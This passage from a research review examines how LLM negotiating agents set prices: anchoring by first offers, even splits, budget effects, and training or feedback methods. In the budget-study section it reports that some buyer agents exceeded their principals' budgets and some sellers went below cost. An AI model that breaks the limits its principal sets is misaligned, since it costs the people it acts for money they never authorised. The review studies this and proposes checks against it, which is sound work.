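| Buyer's model | Seller asks $550 | Seller asks $520 | Buyer makes the first offer |
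|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

For each dollar off the asking price, the agreed price fell by 42, 49 and 18 cents respectively. An equal split would move the agreed price by 50 cents for each dollar of change in a walk-away price. The first two figures are close to that, even though an asking price limits neither side. When the buyers made the first offer, two of them paid $9.50 and $20.70 less than in the $520 version, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $9.60 more.

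Self-play gives the same result for opening offers. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had each of four models haggle with a copy of itself over 161 items from online classified adverts. The seller's target price was higher than the buyer's. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target. In another, they also warned the buyer about this tactic. The next table, calculated from the published scores, shows the resulting rise in the agreed price as a percentage of the gap between the two targets.

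| Model on both sides | Seller told to open high | Buyer warned as well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 29% |
| Llama 3 | 44% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 15% |

In one apartment rental negotiation between two copies of GPT-4o, the seller's opening price rose from $2,550 to $2,750, and the agreed price rose from $2,150 to $2,450. The instruction to the seller may have made it tougher throughout, so the higher opening offer may not account for the whole increase in the agreed price. The agents had no walk-away prices, so we don't know whether a firm limit would have protected the buyer.

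A strong first offer pulls a deal towards the model's default only if the model sets that offer without regard to the principal's limit. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, found such first offers when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each negotiated against a copy of itself. Each of the 100 games used a seller's cost drawn from 20 to 40 and a buyer's value drawn from 60 to 80. The sellers' first offers clustered on 50 and other multiples of 5, whatever the cost.

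Ríos and colleagues also report that opening and final prices were strongly correlated, at 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both prices were first converted into shares of the surplus. If every seller opened at 60 and every sale closed at 50, the two shares would still have a rank correlation of about 0.9, because both are calculated from the same changing limits.

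Liang and Xu found a correlation of 0.911 between the opening and final quantities when the buyer opened, and a weaker one when the seller did. But only their buyers knew whether demand was high, and high demand could raise both quantities without one influencing the other. The experiments that changed the opening are therefore much better evidence of its influence than either set of correlations.

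A visible market price may also make agents less responsive to other information. When Zhang and colleagues switched from invented prices to real Amazon products with a public reference price, all 11 models they retested became less sensitive to hints in the other side's messages. The researchers suggest that the reference price partly shielded the agents from those hints, but this is an inference because the range of possible prices changed too.

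### Even splits, eagerness and roles

An equal division can waste possible gains, as with the chairs and lamps. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two agents shared resources for projects with different needs, and in 12.5% of rounds both asked for the same amount of a resource. About half of those rounds ended in an allocation worse than the pair could have achieved. The study interprets equal division as a shortcut that spares the agents from finding out what each needs. This motive is an inference, although the habit itself is well documented.

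Some even splitting comes from the experimenters' rules. In the grocery negotiations of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the software set the price halfway between the bid and the ask once they met or crossed. Not every model leans towards an even split. When Ríos and colleagues widened the bargaining range from 10 to 90 in self-play, sellers gained more than buyers in narrow ranges and less in wide ones. The advantage shifted to buyers at a width of about 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

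Eagerness to agree is a plausible cause, but researchers have mostly observed it rather than manipulated it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models tended to make generous proposals that the other side was likely to accept. Agents based on GPT-4o still gained as much as people did, so this style doesn't always lead to worse results. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash buyers gave up 67% of their remaining gain in each round, the most of the five models. They won the smallest share of the surplus (24.3%) and had the lowest deal rate (86.4%). The tournament compared only five models, which differ in many ways, so we can't tell how much the quick concessions contributed to these results.

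The evidence is clearer that a model can do better in one role than in the other. When o3 negotiated with itself in that tournament, the seller took 67.7% of the surplus, compared with 51.5% when DeepSeek-V3 negotiated with itself. The seller always posted the first price, which may have helped, but this was true for both models, so they must have used the seller's position differently. It is unclear how much of o3's advantage as a seller came from the role and how much from going first.

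### Bigger budgets, smaller discounts

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a buyer's limit rises. Its team is different from the one behind *PieArena*. Nine models bargained with each other and with themselves over 50 products, including cars, electronics and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer opened and was told to get the lowest possible price within one of five budgets. For a Toyota Camry in their data, the budgets would be as follows.

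| Budget | How it was set | Amount for the Camry |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20% above the retail price | $32,394 |
| Retail | The retail price | $26,995 |
| Middle | Halfway between retail and wholesale | $24,296 |
| Wholesale | The wholesale cost | $21,596 |
| Low | 20% below the wholesale cost | $17,277 |

Buyers with bigger budgets got smaller discounts. The largest and smallest average discounts differed by nearly 9% of the retail price. On the Camry, that would be about $2,400 across a $15,100 range of budgets, or 16 cents for each extra dollar of budget. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with budgets at or above the retail price tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it came within budget.

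Part of the trend is arithmetic, because a buyer who can spend only $24,296 on the Camry has to get 10% off or walk away, even if its agent bargains no harder. The discount formula also uses the last price proposed, whether or not the buyer accepted it, so the 16 cents is a rough figure. The cleanest comparison is between the two highest budgets, because neither forces a discount. With the highest budget, some buyers paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. This overpaying occurred with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen2.5 models, but not with the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini or o3.

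Buyers exceeded their budgets in 0.4% to 3.0% of negotiations for six of the nine models, and in 11.8% for the worst, Qwen2.5-7B. No buyer did so when the budget was at or above the retail price. Sellers went below the wholesale cost in 0.3% to 7.9% of negotiations.

These results combine all the pairings, and only one in nine was self-play. Zhu and colleagues also chart the average discount for every pairing, including each model with itself. On 39 cases that several pairings had all completed, DeepSeek-R1 buyers got an average discount of 6.1% from DeepSeek-R1 sellers and 17.4% from GPT-3.5 sellers. Neither the chart nor this comparison separates results by budget, so they don't show how two copies respond when the budget changes.

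### When a buyer doesn't want the price to respond

A price that rises with the buyer's maximum is responsive, but the buyer may have good reason to object. Suppose a bicycle is worth $100 to him and the seller's minimum is $40. If his agent's limit is $100, an equal split gives a price of $70 and he gains $30. Then he gets a bonus at work and raises the limit to $120, although the bicycle is still worth only $100 to him. An equal split now gives a price of $80, so his gain falls to $20.

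If his old bicycle had broken instead, making a replacement worth $120 to him, he would gain $40 by paying the same $80 price. The agents would behave identically in both cases, but in the first they would have treated the money he could spend as the value he placed on the bicycle.

The prompts of Zhu and colleagues gave the buyer only a budget, so a bigger budget was no reason to pay more. If the buyer could get the same car elsewhere at the retail price, that was his walk-away price, however much money he had. The seller benefits when the buyer's agent spends as much as it is allowed to.

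With a positive slope, the price rises with the buyer's maximum, so a buyer who can spend more also tends to pay more. He can at least tell his agent separately what the item is worth to him, what it costs elsewhere and how much it may spend. He could also understate his maximum, as buyers do in the Chatterjee–Samuelson equilibrium, but then he would lose some deals worth making.

### How a series of offers can find a limit

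Bergemann and colleagues' tournament suggests how agents with private limits can do better than they would by using a habitual price. When selling, the strongest model, o3, opened at about three times its cost on average, while the other four opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin each round, faster than any other seller. It won 77.0% of the surplus and still closed 95.6% of the deals worth making. When buying, it conceded more slowly than any other model and won 47.2% of the surplus.

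When a seller lowers her price in steps, the final price can depend on the buyer's maximum even if he never reveals it. A bicycle seller with a $40 minimum who followed o3's average pattern would ask for about $122, then $77, then $57. A buyer who accepts the first price within his limit would pay $122 if his maximum is $130, $77 if it is $100, and $57 if it is $70. The price also depends on the seller's minimum. If it were $60, she would ask for about $182, $115 and $85, and the buyer with the $100 maximum would pay $85 instead of $77, which is 40 cents more for each dollar added to her minimum. Real buyers make counteroffers, so actual prices would follow this pattern less closely.

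Bergemann and colleagues describe o3's approach as price discrimination, in which the seller finds out how much each buyer will pay. They point out that o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7% from another copy of itself. This shows that the price depended on how well the buyer's model resisted, but not that it depended on the buyer's maximum.

They also sorted the results into five groups by the buyer's maximum. As a buyer, o3 won 44% to 50% of the surplus in every group, while Gemini 2.5 Flash won 17% in the lowest group and 30% in the highest. But a higher maximum usually meant a more expensive item, and both agents could look up past prices, so a pair that always settled near an item's usual price could also have had fairly steady shares. Dividing each price and its two limits by the item's usual price would make it possible to estimate both slopes properly from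 these 15,000 negotiations.

### Misjudging the other side or bargaining badly

An agent that settles too close to its default may have misread the other side, or it may have read the other side correctly and bargained badly. Zhang and colleagues designed TERMS-Bench to distinguish these cases. In the test described earlier, the agent first gets the correct probabilities for the script's hidden information, then the information itself. If the probabilities improve its results, it had judged the evidence poorly, and any shortfall that remains once it has the information comes from bad bargaining.

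Claude Opus 4.6 got worse results than the best strategy. Poor judgement accounted for 18% of the gap and bad bargaining for 29%. The other 53% closed only when the agent learned the actual facts. For Grok 4.20, 18% of the gap came from poor judgement, 82% from not knowing the facts, and almost none from bad bargaining. GPT-4o-mini's gap came almost entirely from bad bargaining.

Better estimates didn't guarantee better deals. Grok 4.20 estimated the hidden information most accurately of the 13 models but won 60% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 won 69%. A simple script that moved 30% closer to its limit with every offer won 39%, more than GPT-4o-mini's 19%.

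Each model also had a recognisable bargaining style. Some opened ambitiously and held firm, while others made large concessions or accepted quickly. These styles varied much more between models than they did when one model faced six kinds of opponent. So a model's default can be a pattern of concessions as well as a price, and better information about the other side may not change that pattern.

### Training and feedback

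Bergemann and colleagues tested whether smaller models could learn to bargain better by training two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, to play both buyer and seller. First they had the models imitate negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. Then they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, with GPT-4.1 as the opponent.

Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share rose from 22.4% to 40.8% as a buyer and from 32.5% to 60.6% as a seller. But the larger model became so selective as a seller that its deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%.

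Reinforcement learning reversed both changes. The larger model's deal rate as a seller rose to 99.0%, and its share of the surplus returned to 40.2%, close to its starting value. The smaller model's share as a buyer fell back to 20.4%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward. A profitable deal earned points in proportion to the agent's share of the surplus, but walking away and accepting a losing deal both earned none, so the model had no reason to prefer walking away to a losing deal. When no acceptable price existed and the opponent was o3-mini, the smaller model accepted losing prices as a seller in 4.0% of cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

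Training one model for both roles can improve its results in both against another model, but not against itself, because when two copies trade, a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. Training might still make each copy follow its principal's limit better, but Bergemann and colleagues didn't test the trained models in self-play or measure slopes. The most promising sign is that after imitation, the smaller model's share as a buyer no longer collapsed when its maximum was low. Against o3-mini, its share in the lowest fifth of maximums rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. As in the tournament, though, grouping by maximum also separated cheap items from expensive ones.

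Self-play training also has a problem if it rewards the pair's total gain. With limits of $40 and $100, a bicycle sale produces $60 of total gain at any acceptable price, so a pair that always settles at $70 gets the same reward as a pair that adjusts the price to the limits. Rewarding each copy for its own gain gives both a reason to use their limits, but it may only teach one side to take more. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only the buyer against an untrained copy, the price shifted strongly in the buyer's favour. A more direct approach would be to run the same sale with different limits and reward the pair for coming close to an agreed benchmark, such as an equal split. A simulator has both limits, so it could calculate that reward.

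*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* describes a feedback method that improves average results without retraining. The buyer's agent is told to consider a score with three parts: its share of the surplus, how far it has brought the price down from the seller's first asking price, and how closely the product matches what the buyer wanted. The maximum score is 3. The researchers weighted the parts to fit people's judgements of which negotiations were better.

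When DeepSeek-V3.2 negotiated both sides of a single-product sale, feedback raised the buyer's average score from 1.675 to 1.875. Only the buyer used it, so any lower price came at the seller's expense. Some of the gains with other models came from closing more deals. Against a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller, GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 1.143 to 1.450 while its deal rate rose from 73.0% to 97.1%. If failed talks scored zero, as the published figures suggest, its score per completed deal fell slightly, from 1.57 to 1.49.

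These results don't show whether the price became more sensitive to the buyer's maximum or the seller's cost. A lower price always scores better, whatever the buyer's maximum, so the score gives the buyer's agent no reason to pay more when that maximum rises. The score might make the price follow the seller's cost more closely, because it prompts the agent to estimate that cost. In one example, the agent guessed that the cost was about $400 and calculated that paying $450 would win half the surplus. Rerunning the camera sale with different costs and maximums would show whether the price became more sensitive to either.

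### Limits, targets and replays

Stating a limit clearly is necessary, but the instructions should also say how to use it. Suppose the bicycle seller tells her agent to open $50 above her minimum. If the minimum rises from $40 to $60, the agent's opening price rises from $90 to $110. Even if the buyer's copy opens at $50 both times, the midpoint between the two opening offers rises from $70 to $80. A buyer who knows the formula can work out the seller's minimum by subtracting $50 from her agent's opening price, so she should vary the margin.

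A fixed target can have the opposite effect. In Shah and colleagues' house sale, all the models' buyers opened at $225,000, the target in the printed buyer prompts, when they could exchange only numbers. People opened nearer the midpoint. Anyone who changes an agent's limit should also change its target, or the agent may keep bargaining for the old one.

Warnings and longer reasoning give partial protection against an extreme opening offer. In Takenami and colleagues' experiment, warning the buyer reduced the resulting price increase by about one-sixth to one-half. The increase disappeared when they replaced the Qwen2.5 buyer with QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, and also warned QwQ. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 resisted better than GPT-4o only when the researchers warned it.

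Software can check the final price against the principal's limit and block any deal that breaks it. This would have stopped every over-budget purchase in Zhu and colleagues' study, but not the purchases above the retail price by buyers whose budgets covered them. A second check against the retail price would have caught those. Neither check would help a seller whose agent accepts $70 when it could have got $80.

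A seller can check for that kind of loss by rerunning the sale between two copies with only the minimum price changed. If prices vary with a standard deviation of $8, 30 runs at each minimum give a margin of error of about $4 on the difference in average price, enough to tell a $10 change from no change. If the price didn't change, the seller could rewrite the instructions and test again before approaching a real buyer.

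She wouldn't know the real buyer's instructions, so she would have to try several plausible maximum prices. But if he used the same model, her practice opponent would have the same habits as the real one, making the rehearsal more realistic than it would be for a human buyer. He could rehearse too, but nobody has tested whether prices would then follow the two limits more closely.
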